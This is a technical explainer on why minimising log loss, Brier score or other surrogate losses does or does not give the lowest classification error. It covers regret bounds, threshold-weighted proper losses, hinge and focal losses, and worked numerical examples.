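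The error rate behaves differently, as Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, worked out for two classes. Picking the wrong side of 1/2 raises the probability of error from the smaller of η and 1 − η to the larger, an increase of |2η − 1|. Averaged over training samples,

error rate at x = Bayes error at x + |2η − 1| × probability that p is on the wrong side of 1/2

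If the predictions roughly follow a normal distribution, the last probability depends on how many standard deviations the average prediction is from 1/2. The distance between the average prediction and η no longer matters, provided both are on the same side of 1/2. One example has η = 0.70 and two training methods, one biased but stable and the other unbiased but variable.

| | Average p | Standard deviation | Expected squared error | Chance of the wrong side | Excess error |
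|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased method | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.0205 | 2.3% | 0.9 points |
| Unbiased method | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.0196 | 7.7% | 3.1 points |

The unbiased method has slightly better probabilities but more than three times the excess error. If the average prediction is on the wrong side of 1/2, however, low variance increases the error. A method with no variance would pick the wrong label every time, while one with more variance would occasionally pick the right one.

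Friedman argues that naive Bayes and some other simple methods mostly have the harmless kind of bias, which pulls predictions towards the overall frequency of class 1. (In the spam example, naive Bayes errs in the opposite direction, which is equally harmless if the prediction doesn't cross 1/2.) He tested the idea on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which estimate the probability of class 1 as its share among the K training cases most similar to the new one. In his simulation, each case has 20 features, but only the first matters. The case belongs to class 1 if that feature is above 1/2, so the Bayes error is zero. For each training set size, he found the K with the lowest squared error and the K with the lowest error rate.

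| Training cases | Lowest squared error of p | K that achieves it | Lowest error rate | K that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.165 | 10 | 16.5% | 57 |
| 1,600 | 0.108 | 15 | 3.9% | 773 |
| 12,800 | 0.083 | 17 | 1.3% | 7,953 |

With 128 times as much data, the squared error only halves, while the error rate falls to less than a tenth. The best K for the labels averages over 62% of the training set. These predictions are poor probabilities because they are all pulled strongly towards 1/2 when the true values are 0 and 1, but nearly all of them are on the right side of 1/2.

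This only works if the predictions are pulled towards 1/2. When Friedman made class 1 three times as common as class 0, the average predictions moved towards 3/4, and many cases of class 0 ended up on the wrong side of 1/2. With 12,800 training cases, the error rate was 10.5%. Subtracting 1/4 from every prediction reduced it to 1.6%. Friedman designed the simulation to make the effect large and warns that it may not be typical of real problems.

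Domingos and Pazzani found a similar effect in artificial problems whose classes follow a set of logical rules. With unlimited data, the decision trees, converted into rules, would reach 100% accuracy and naive Bayes only 65 to 70%. But with up to about 1,000 training cases, naive Bayes was more accurate because its predictions varied less from one training set to the next.

### A limit on the damage

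Friedman's expression for the cost of a wrong label also leads to a bound that holds for any model, however its probabilities came about. Averaging the cost over all cases gives

excess error = average of |2η − 1| over all cases, counting 0 where p and η are on the same side of 1/2

If p and η are on opposite sides, 1/2 lies between them, so the distance from η to 1/2 is at most the distance from η to p. Since |2η − 1| is twice the distance from η to 1/2,

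excess error ≤ 2 × average of |p − η|

Both steps are standard, and Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) start from them in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*. For model A, the average of |p − η| is 0.035, so the bound is 7 percentage points. The actual excess is 5 points. For model B, the bound is 26 points and the actual excess is zero.

In practice η is unknown, so it is more useful to have a bound in terms of the excess loss. The excess Brier score is the average of (p − η)². An average is never larger than the square root of the average of the squares, so

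excess error ≤ 2 × √(excess Brier score)

For log loss, one more step is necessary. At a given η, the excess log loss is zero when p = η, and its slope as p changes is (p − η)/(p(1 − p)). Because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the slope is at least four times as steep as the distance from η. Adding up the slope on the way from η to p gives

excess log loss at x ≥ 2(p − η)²

This is the two-class case of Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It means that the average of (p − η)² is at most half the excess log loss, and putting this into the Brier bound gives

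excess error ≤ √(2 × excess log loss)

| Excess log loss | Largest excess error the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 points |
| 0.02 | 20 points |
| 0.005 | 10 points |
| 0.0002 | 2 points |
| 0.00005 | 1 point |

An excess log loss as small as 0.02 can come with 20 percentage points of excess error. For example, if η = 0.6 for every case and the model predicts just under 1/2, the excess log loss is 0.0201, and the model is wrong 60% of the time when 40% was possible. Because the bound on excess error grows with the square root of the excess log loss, halving the bound requires an excess log loss one quarter as large.

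There is no bound in the other direction, because a model with the lowest possible error rate can have any excess log loss, even infinite.

Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2018), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, prove a more general version of the bound for every loss whose excess is at least some fixed multiple of (p − η)². It also covers measures other than the error rate, provided that the threshold is the best one for the measure. One such measure is the F-measure, which combines the share of class 1 cases that the model finds with the share of its class 1 labels that are right. The bound for the F-measure is the bound for the error rate divided by the frequency of class 1, so it is a hundred times weaker if only 1% of cases belong to class 1.

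With more than two classes, suppose the model picks class j when class k has the highest true probability. The excess error at x is ηₖ − ηⱼ, as Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, also state. The model picked j, so pⱼ is at least pₖ, and therefore

ηₖ − ηⱼ ≤ (ηₖ − pₖ) + (pⱼ − ηⱼ) ≤ sum over all classes of |pᵢ − ηᵢ|

The general form of Pinsker's inequality bounds this sum by the square root of twice the excess log loss at x. The bound for log loss is therefore the same for any number of classes. If the Brier score is summed over all classes, the excess error is at most √(2 × excess Brier score). This agrees with the two-class bound because summing over both classes doubles the score.

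### Which losses lead to the right label?

The bound implies that if the excess log loss goes to zero, so does the excess error. Many classifiers are trained with other losses, some of which don't involve probabilities. Zhang in 2004, and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe in 2006, worked out which of these surrogate losses give the same guarantee.

In their setting the model produces a score s, which can be any real number, and the label is class 1 if s is positive. The loss is φ(s) when the case belongs to class 1 and φ(−s) when it belongs to class 0, so φ should be small for large positive values. Log loss has this form, with φ(s) = ln(1 + e^(−s)) and p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The expected loss at x is

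ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s)

A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever η differs from 1/2, scores with the wrong sign cannot bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to its minimum. Driving the excess loss to zero then drives the excess error to zero. (The name is unfortunate, since this property of a loss has nothing to do with calibrated probabilities.)

For a convex φ, the loss is classification-calibrated exactly when φ is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. At s = 0, the slope of the expected loss is (2η − 1) times the slope of φ. If η is above 1/2, this is negative, so the expected loss falls as the score rises above zero, and by convexity no negative score can do better than zero. If η is below 1/2, the same argument shows that the expected loss falls as the score drops below zero, and no positive score can do better than zero.

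Log loss and squared error pass the test, and so does the hinge loss, although η can't be recovered from its minimum. The loss behind the perceptron, an early learning algorithm, is φ(s) = max(0, −s), and it fails because it has a kink at zero. A score of zero gives a loss of zero whatever the class, so a model can minimise this loss by giving every case a score of zero, which provides no information about the label.

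Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe also showed how to find the best possible bound for each convex loss of this kind. Suppose a wrong label at x adds e to the excess error. The smallest excess loss a model can have while making this mistake is that of a score of zero. For log loss this is roughly e²/2, so the bound on the excess error again grows with the square root of the excess loss. For the hinge loss it is exactly e, so the bound is proportional to the excess loss.

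### Why the square root is hard to avoid

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, prove that the square-root rate holds for all the usual smooth losses. For two classes, they require φ to be convex and to curve at zero. They prove similar results for more than two classes, including for the cross-entropy loss used in neural networks. Smooth losses are easier to minimise with gradient descent, so practitioners seemed to have to choose between easy training and a linear bound.

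*Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, no bound on the distance between p and η can shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss. This limit concerns that distance rather than the label. Log loss and the Brier score already reach this rate, so there is no point in looking for a strictly proper loss with a better one.

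In the two-class case, the limit can be seen by plotting the lowest possible expected loss against η. For a proper loss, this gives a curve that bends downwards like an arch. The expected loss of a fixed prediction p is a straight line that touches the curve at η = p, and the excess loss is the gap between the line and the curve. If the curve is smooth, the gap near this point grows with the square of the distance between η and p, so a small excess loss allows a much larger distance. The gap could grow in proportion to the distance only if the curve had a corner there. A proportional bound for all predictions would need a corner at every point, but such a curve can have corners at only countably many points.

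Labels require much less. They change only where the probability crosses 1/2, so an arch with a single corner there is enough for a linear bound. The error rate has such an arch, min{η, 1 − η}, which consists of two straight lines that meet at 1/2.

Cao and colleagues used this freedom in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) to prove that any loss on a finite set of labels has a convex, smooth surrogate with a linear bound. But Mohri and Zhong point out that with more than two classes, the construction gives no explicit formula and doesn't use the ordinary argmax rule.

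Mohri and Zhong's own "linear-core" losses have explicit formulas and keep the argmax rule. Each loss is a straight line for scores between −1 and 1, with smooth curves attached at both ends. The version based on log loss is

φ(s) = 2 ln(1 + e^(1 − s)) for s above 1
φ(s) = 1 + 2 ln 2 − s for s between −1 and 1
φ(s) = 2 + 2 ln(1 + e^(−1 − s)) for s below −1

Outside the straight part, this loss is twice the log loss of a probability calculated from the shifted score, plus a penalty of 2 if the label is wrong. The straight part spreads the jump between right and wrong over a range of scores that all correspond to a probability of 1/2. The loss thus counts errors directly while remaining smooth enough to train on. Mohri and Zhong prove that the excess error is never larger than the excess of this loss. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which requires φ to curve at zero, because this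 φ is straight there.

They calculated both kinds of excess for a single case with η above 1/2, at distances from 0.0001 to 0.1. The excess error was proportional to the excess linear-core loss, but only to the square root of the excess log loss. This advantage disappeared when they shrank the straight part to a tiny interval. They also report an accuracy gain of 2.6% over cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 images with corrupted labels. The theory alone would not imply such a gain, because a linear bound limits how many extra errors can accompany a given excess loss, not how quickly training reduces that excess, and because log loss can do much better than its worst case.

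### Why cases near 1/2 matter most

The worst case for log loss has every case close to 1/2, where a small mistake in p flips the label. If most cases lie further away, small mistakes are harmless. Audibert and Tsybakov describe this with a condition on the share of cases near 1/2. For every distance t above zero,

share of cases with 0 < |η − 1/2| ≤ t is at most C × t^α

where C is a constant. A larger α means fewer cases near 1/2, and α = 0 means no restriction. (Cases with η exactly 1/2 don't count, because either label is equally good.)

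The student example from the first section has α = 1. With study hours spread evenly between 0 and 40, the share of students whose η is within t of 1/2 is about 2t when t is small. If a model's probabilities are never off by more than 0.05, it can pick the wrong label only for students with η between 0.45 and 0.55, about 10% of the class. Each wrong label raises that student's probability of error by at most 10 points, so the excess error is at most about 1 point. The general bound, twice the average of |p − η|, could be as high as 10 points.

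If the largest mistake in p is ε, the same reasoning gives

excess error ≤ 2C × ε^(1 + α)

Usually we know only the average squared mistake in the probabilities, so a model may still be badly off in a few cases. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that the excess error is then at most a constant times the excess Brier score raised to the power (1 + α)/(2 + α).

| α | Power of the excess Brier score | Fall in the bound when the excess Brier score falls 100-fold |
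|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| 1 | 2/3 | 22-fold |
| 2 | 3/4 | 32-fold |
| No cases near 1/2 | 1 | 100-fold |

The last row follows from a short argument. Suppose no case has η within t of 1/2. A wrong label then requires |p − η| to be at least t, so its cost, at most 2|p − η|, is also at most 2(p − η)²/t. Averaging, and using Pinsker's inequality again, gives

excess error ≤ 2 × excess Brier score / t
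excess error ≤ excess log loss / t

If η is always below 0.3 or above 0.7, so that t = 0.2, an excess log loss of 0.001 limits the excess error to at most 0.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 under the general bound.

These results changed the view that plug-in classifiers, which estimate η and then apply the threshold, learn more slowly than classifiers chosen from a given set of decision rules for making the fewest training errors. Audibert and Tsybakov show that the earlier results that suggested this did not compare the methods fairly, because they rested on different assumptions about the data for each. With a single feature spread fairly evenly over an interval, and an η that changes at a limited rate, the guaranteed excess error of a plug-in classifier shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of training cases. If α = 1, it shrinks like n^(−2/3), so a tenfold reduction takes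 about 32 times as much data instead of 1,000 times as much.

In some settings the excess error falls faster than 1/n, which earlier researchers had thought impossible. But this requires unusual populations, such as one where a gap in the features separates the cases with η above 1/2 from those with η below it. The excess error can then fall exponentially with n.

### What the guarantee requires

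All these bounds use the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus that of the best possible classifier, the one that predicts η everywhere. Calculating them therefore requires an estimate of the lowest possible loss as well as the model's loss on test data. Suppose a model has a log loss of 0.35. If η is always 0.1 or 0.9, the lowest possible log loss is 0.325, so the excess is 0.025 and the general bound allows 22 points of excess error. If the features determine the class completely, the lowest possible log loss is zero, and the bound allows 84 points.

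The model family must also include a model close to η. Mao and colleagues split the excess loss into two parts. More data and better training can reduce the first part, the gap between the trained model and the best model in its family, but not the second, the gap between that best model and η. If the second gap is 0.08 in log loss, the general bound never falls below 40 points, however large the training set.

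Mao, Mohri and Zhong also state bounds that compare a model only with others in its family. These bounds contain an extra term, the minimisability gap, which is the lowest average loss any single model in the family can reach, minus the average loss if the best model could be chosen separately for each x. When the family can produce any score at any single x but not every combination of scores, as with linear classifiers that have unrestricted weights, this gap equals the difference in loss between the best model in the family and η. The bound then allows the model with the lowest log loss in the family to make more errors than another model in it.

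## What does a proper loss reward that the choice of label ignores?

The best threshold for choosing a label depends on how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative, so people with different priorities need different thresholds. A proper loss adds up the harm from wrong decisions over all these thresholds, so it can keep falling even when no label changes at the one threshold in use.

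### When the most probable class is the wrong choice

A false positive is a case of class 0 that gets label 1, and a false negative is a case of class 1 that gets label 0. At a given x, label 1 has an expected cost of (1 − η) × (cost of a false positive), and label 0 has an expected cost of η × (cost of a false negative). Label 1 is therefore cheaper when

η > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

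In practice, p takes the place of η.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to start antibiotics before the test results for a dangerous infection arrive. Patients with these symptoms have a 10% chance of being infected. Treating a healthy patient causes 1 unit of harm, and failing to treat an infected one causes 19. The threshold for treatment is therefore a 1/20, or 5%, chance of infection, so the doctor should treat even though the patient is probably healthy. For a thousand such patients, treating everyone means 900 wrong labels and 900 units of harm. Under the argmax rule, the doctor would treat no one, which reduces the wrong labels to 100 but increases the harm to 1,900 units.

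A model that predicts 0.03 for these patients assigns them the same argmax label as one that predicts 0.10. But with a treatment threshold of 0.05, a prediction of 0.03 would lead the doctor to withhold treatment.

People often disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Flores and colleagues mention prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally. Patients differ in how they would weigh them, so one model may have to be used with many thresholds.

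### A proper loss as a sum over thresholds

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so we can scale them to add up to 1. If a false positive costs t and a false negative costs 1 − t, the threshold is t. The cost of using the prediction p at this threshold is

t, if y = 0 and p is above t
1 − t, if y = 1 and p is not above t
0 otherwise

Now give each threshold a weight w(t) that is not negative, and add up the weighted costs:

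loss = ∫ w(t) × (cost at threshold t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Every loss of this form is proper. Reporting η gives the correct decision at every threshold, so no other report has a lower expected loss at any of them. The loss is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. If an interval had none, changing the report within it would not change the expected loss.

Schervish proved the converse in 1989, so essentially every proper loss for two classes is a weighted sum of this kind. Buja and colleagues trace the result for smooth losses to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician Hand independently rediscovered these weighted sums.

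When y = 0, the prediction p receives a penalty of t at every threshold t below p, so the loss is the integral of t × w(t) from 0 to p, where w(t) is the weight on threshold t. The slope of the loss at p is p × w(p), so dividing it by p gives the weight w(p).

| Loss | Penalty when y = 0 | Slope | Weight at threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | p² | 2p | 2 |
| Log loss | −ln(1 − p) | 1/(1 − p) | 1/(t(1 − t)) |
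| Error rate | 0 below 1/2, 1 above | a jump at 1/2 | all at t = 1/2 |

A false positive at t = 1/2 costs 1/2, so the error rate needs a weight of 2 there to count each error as 1. The case y = 1 gives the same weights. For log loss, for example, the integral of (1 − t)/(t(1 − t)) from p to 1 is −ln p. (Some tables give squared error a weight of 1. In Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, this is because they halve the squared difference.)

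The excess loss also becomes easier to interpret. The predictions p and η lead to different decisions only at thresholds between them. At such a threshold, deciding by p raises the expected cost by |η − t|, so

excess loss at x = ∫ w(t) × |η − t| dt, for t between p and η

With a constant weight of 2, this is (p − η)². With all the weight at 1/2, it is zero if p and η are on the same side of 1/2. If they are on opposite sides, it is |2η − 1|, the amount that a wrong label adds to the error probability in Friedman's formula.

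*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining several forecasts into one, checks the log-loss weights numerically. For simple averaging in one simulated setting, the weighted losses add up to 0.0891 bits per round, the same as the excess log loss computed directly.

### Why 0.95 and 0.99 are far apart for log loss

The log-loss weight is 4 at a threshold of 1/2, 21 at 0.95 and 101 at 0.99. The table compares two predictions that are each 0.04 too low.

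| η | p | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 4 points |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.0247 | 0.0016 | 0 |

Correcting the second prediction lowers the log loss nearly eight times as much as correcting the first, but only the first correction changes the argmax label. Training with log loss therefore strongly favors accurate probabilities near 0 and 1, even if this doesn't lower the error rate.

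The effort is useful to anyone with a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99, for whom a false positive is 19 to 99 times as bad as a false negative. A mail program that deletes suspected spam without asking the user might need such a threshold. The effort is wasted for someone who only sorts mail into two folders with a threshold of 1/2.

As Flores and colleagues point out, log loss spreads its weight over thresholds t evenly in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are t/(1 − t). Thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 cover odds from 1 to 9, and thresholds from 0.9 to 0.988 cover odds from 9 to 81. Both are ninefold increases, so log loss gives the two ranges the same total weight. The Brier score gives the second range less than a quarter as much weight as the first.

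Buja and colleagues think log loss may have a weakness in how heavily it relies on extreme probabilities. The loss behind boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers, puts even more weight on them. On the probability scale, its weight is 1/(t(1 − t))^(3/2), which is about 127 times as large at 0.99 as at 1/2, compared with 25 times for log loss. They think boosting succeeds "not because but in spite of its loss function", since its very flexible models can fit the probabilities well everywhere.

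### Two strictly proper losses that disagree

A model with p = η everywhere is best under every proper loss, but the ranking of imperfect models can change when the weights change. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, one with η = 0.70 and the other with η = 0.99. Model C gives the wrong probability for the first kind, and model D for the second.

| | η | Model C: p | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss | Model D: p | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss |
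|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.0216 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Second kind | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.0049 | 0.0518 |
| Average | | | 0.0050 | 0.0108 | | 0.0025 | 0.0259 |

Model D has the better Brier score, and model C has the better log loss. Both models always pick class 1, so they have the same error rate, 15.5%, which is also the Bayes error.

Model C's mistake affects thresholds between 0.60 and 0.70, where the log-loss weight is between 4 and 5. Model D's mistake affects thresholds between 0.92 and 0.99, where the weight rises from 14 to 101. D is therefore the better choice at a threshold of 0.65, and C is better at 0.95. Knowing that both losses are strictly proper isn't enough to decide which model is better, because strictly proper losses can weight thresholds differently.

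### Choosing the weights

If we know roughly which thresholds matter, we can put the weight there. Buja and colleagues propose weights of the form

w(t) = t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1)

Log loss has α = β = 0, and the Brier score has α = β = 1 (apart from the factor of 2). Larger values of α and β concentrate the weight around α/(α + β). One test of this used 724 patient records from a well-known diabetes dataset, with 400 random splits into training and test data. Half of the splits were used for a logistic regression trained with log loss, and the other half for a similar model with weights concentrated near 0.9. The second model had clearly lower costs at a threshold of 0.95, a borderline advantage at 0.9, and marginally higher costs at 1/2.

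Such weights can make training harder. With the logistic function that usually turns scores into probabilities, the loss is convex only if α and β are both between −1 and 0. This range includes log loss but not the Brier score.

It's also easy to put the weight on the wrong thresholds. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same family to score AI agents' forecasts of whether they will complete a task. One version has α = 2 and β = 4, which favours low thresholds. The paper associates low thresholds with a heavier emphasis on agents that confidently expect success and then fail. But at a low threshold, a false positive is penalised less than a false negative. If the weights add up to 1, the loss is 1/3 for forecasting certain success before a failure and 2/3 for forecasting certain failure before a success. Swapping α and β would reverse these losses.

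Flores and colleagues suggest a simpler method for a known range of thresholds. They raise every prediction below the range to the bottom of the range, lower every prediction above it to the top, and calculate the Brier score from the results. They then subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment. If the doctor's threshold is between 0.02 and 0.10, predictions of 0.30 and 0.90 both become 0.10. The difference between them no longer counts, because the doctor would treat the patient either way.

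### When a wrong label gets the better score

With two classes, a prediction with the right label always has a lower log loss and Brier score than one with the wrong label. With more classes, a single prediction with the wrong label can score better than one with the right label. For example, with the Brier score summed over all classes, the prediction (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) has the right label if the first class occurs, and it scores 0.653. The prediction (0.51, 0.49, 0) has the wrong label if the second class occurs, but it scores 0.520, which is better.

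Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, works out how large a penalty for wrong labels must be to keep a prediction with the wrong label from scoring better than one with the right label. With K classes, a prediction with the right label can have a Brier score of almost 1 − 1/K if it is nearly uniform, while one with the wrong label can score as low as about 1/2 if two classes nearly tie. Any penalty above the difference, 1/2 − 1/K, is therefore enough. An earlier proposal used 1 − 1/K, which is four times as large when K = 3.

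The new loss is still strictly proper, because it adds a multiple of the error, which is proper, to a strictly proper loss. With two classes, the penalty only adds weight at t = 1/2. It may or may not help select better models. In Ahmadian's experiments with ten classes, the selected models improved on average as the penalty grew, but the differences could have been due to chance, and the pattern did not appear with 47 classes.

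### Hinge loss

Support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier before neural networks took over, train on the hinge loss. In the notation of the previous section, where a positive score s means class 1, it is

φ(s) = max(0, 1 − s)

For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss at x is

η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + s) = 1 − (2η − 1)s

This is a straight line. If η is above 1/2, the loss falls as s rises to 1, and raising s further never lowers it. If η is below 1/2, the best score is −1. The minimiser thus gives the Bayes label but no other information about η. ETH Zurich's *Population minimizers of different loss functions* lists it alongside the minimisers of squared error and log loss. The table shows these minimisers for two values of η.

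| Loss | Best score | Best score at η = 0.51 | Best score at η = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, φ(s) = (1 − s)² | 2η − 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Log loss | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.04 | 4.60 |
| Hinge loss | 1 or −1 | 1 | 1 |

For scores s between −1 and 1, setting p = (1 + s)/2 turns the hinge loss into 2|p − y|, twice the absolute difference from the first section. This loss rewards exaggerated probabilities, but the exaggeration doesn't change the chosen label because it is always towards the more likely class.

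But the trained classifier is tied to the threshold of 1/2. If a false negative turns out to be 19 times as bad as a false positive, you can't tell from the ideal scores which cases have η above 0.05. Zhu and Hastie recommend replacing the hinge loss with log loss. They expect it to give similar labels, and it also provides probabilities. The disadvantage is that the classifier then depends on every training case, while many of them usually have no effect on a support vector machine.

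### Focal loss and label smoothing

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, reduces the penalty for cases that the model already predicts well. If p is the probability given to the class that occurred, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ × ln p

Focal loss with γ = 0 is log loss. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that the minimiser of focal loss ranks the classes in the order of their true probabilities, so the argmax rule still picks the Bayes label. They also prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two classes, the minimiser is then underconfident unless η is 0, 1/2 or 1.

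| Prediction that minimises focal loss, γ = 2 | True probability η |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.997 |

When p is 0.70, focal loss multiplies the penalty by 0.3² = 0.09 if class 1 occurs and by 0.7² = 0.49 if class 0 occurs. Class 1 is about ten times as likely, but raising p further would reduce the loss only slightly if class 1 occurs and increase it much more if class 0 occurs. A threshold of 1/2 still gives the right label, but a threshold of 0.8 gives class 0 when the right choice is class 1. With many classes, focal loss can also cause overconfidence, though never when the highest predicted probability is above 1/2.

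Unlike with hinge loss, the true probabilities can be recovered from the minimiser. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give a formula for any number of classes:

ηᵢ = h(pᵢ) / (h(p₁) + … + h(p_K)), with h(p) = p / ((1 − p)^γ − γ(1 − p)^(γ − 1) × p ln p)

For two classes, *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) shows that focal loss is a proper loss applied to probabilities that a fixed map has already transformed. The map needs no extra data and doesn't change which class has the highest probability.

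The correction assumes that training has found the minimiser, which often doesn't happen with real networks. In tests by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, it greatly improved calibration on photographs of house numbers but worsened it on CIFAR-10 under standard training. They think the networks had overfitted the smaller CIFAR-10 training set and become overconfident, and that the underconfidence from focal loss partly offset this. The best values of γ support this explanation. Without the correction, the best γ was 0 for a network with 8 layers, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers, and it rose to 3 when they trained the largest network on only a tenth of the data.

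Label smoothing changes the targets instead of the loss. With K classes and a small number ε, the class that occurred gets a target of 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class gets ε/K. The average target for class i is then (1 − ε)ηᵢ + ε/K. Because log loss is strictly proper, this average is also the prediction that minimises it:

pᵢ = (1 − ε)ηᵢ + ε/K

With two classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing turns a true probability of 0.99 into 0.941 and a probability of 1 into 0.95. The order of the classes and the argmax stay the same, and solving the equation for ηᵢ recovers the true probabilities. People use smoothing against overconfidence because the loss no longer rewards moving from 0.95 towards 0.99. Combining smoothing with focal loss can overcorrect. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained with ε = 0.1, the calibration error rose sharply as γ increased unless they applied their correction.

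### Hinge losses for several classes

With more than two classes, the model gives each class a score vₖ and picks the class with the highest one. The hinge loss has several extensions to this setting, and some of them no longer guarantee even the label. If class y occurs, two common versions are

Crammer–Singer: the largest value of max(0, 1 − (v_y − vⱼ)) over the other classes j
Weston–Watkins: the sum of max(0, 1 − (v_y − vⱼ)) over the other classes j

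Suppose the true probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all three scores are equal, the Crammer–Singer loss is 1 whichever class occurs. Raising the score of the first class by s, up to 1, changes the loss to 1 − s if that class occurs and to 1 + s otherwise. The expected loss becomes

0.4(1 − s) + 0.6(1 + s) = 1 + 0.2s

The loss in effect compares the most probable class with all the others combined, so giving that class the highest score reduces the expected loss only if its probability is above 1/2. Otherwise the scores that minimize the expected loss are all equal, and the argmax rule can't identify the most probable class.

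The Weston–Watkins loss handles this example correctly. Raising the first score by 1 lowers the expected loss from 2 to 1.8. But with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the best scores are 0, 0 and −1, which give an expected loss of 1.75. Putting the first class alone on top would give an expected loss of 1.8. The best scores therefore rule out the third class but leave the first two tied.

Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, analysed several such extensions and proposed repairs for the inconsistent ones. A third version, by Lee, Lin and Wahba, does guarantee the Bayes label. Its scores must add up to zero, and its loss is the sum of max(0, 1 + vⱼ) over every class j that did not occur. If no score is below −1, the expected loss is the sum of (1 − ηⱼ)(1 + vⱼ) over all classes. The terms 1 + vⱼ add up to K, so the expected loss is smallest when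 the whole amount goes to the class with the highest η.

Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel compared nine multiclass support vector machines, including these three. In one test, they placed three classes around a circle, then reassigned 90% of the labels at random, which left class probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% at every point. The Crammer–Singer machine guessed at random, as expected from the calculation above, while the Weston–Watkins machine did well. Wang and Scott (2020) explain this in *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions* by showing that the Weston–Watkins loss suits a different task, sorting the classes into ranked groups with ties allowed. The Crammer–Singer loss suits a classifier that may decline to answer for a penalty of 1/2.

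Yet the version with the guarantee, the Lee–Lin–Wahba machine, often did worst in practice. When Doğan and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a letter-recognition dataset, it reached 12.8% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for Weston–Watkins and 76.6% for Crammer–Singer. The guarantee assumes that the model can produce the ideal scores at every x, and a linear classifier usually cannot.

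## Why can the model with the lowest log loss make far more errors than another in its family?

A linear classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If the true log-odds don't have this form, no choice of weights gives p = η everywhere, and fitting some cases better means fitting others worse. Which cases are fitted worse depends on the training loss. Log loss adds up penalties of different sizes, while the error rate only counts wrong labels, so the line that minimises one can be very different from the line that minimises the other.

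Often the model with the lowest log loss makes only slightly more errors than the best in its family. In the student example, where η(x) = x/(10 + x), the true log-odds of passing follow the curve ln(x/10), but logistic regression can only fit a straight line. If study hours are spread evenly between 0 and 40, the line with the lowest log loss is about 0.071x − 0.96, which crosses zero at 13.5 hours instead of 10. The model therefore predicts that students between 10 and 13.5 hours will fail, although they are more likely to pass. They make up about 9% of all students, but their true chances of passing are only 50% to 57%, so the error rate rises by just 0.7 points. A line that crosses zero at 10 hours would avoid this increase but have a higher log loss.

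### A line that gets 90% of the labels wrong

The damage can be far greater. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, give an example with a single feature and four groups of cases. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| x | Share of cases | Class |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 1 |
| −0.02 | 45% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 45% | 1 |
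| 1 | 5% | 0 |

A line with a positive slope that crosses zero at x = 0 labels the two large groups correctly and the two distant ones wrongly, so its error rate is 10%, the lowest of any line.

Logistic regression picks a different line. The data look the same if we reverse the sign of x and swap the classes, so the best constant is zero and only the slope w remains to be chosen. The average log loss is

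0.1 × ln(1 + e^w) + 0.9 × ln(1 + e^(−0.02w))

where the first term comes from the distant cases and the second from the near ones. It is lowest at w = −2.29.

| Slope | Log loss, distant cases | Log loss, near cases | Average log loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.29 | 0.096 | 0.716 | 0.654 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | no preference |
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.683 | 0.746 | 10% |
| 100 | 100.0 | 0.127 | 10.11 | 10% |

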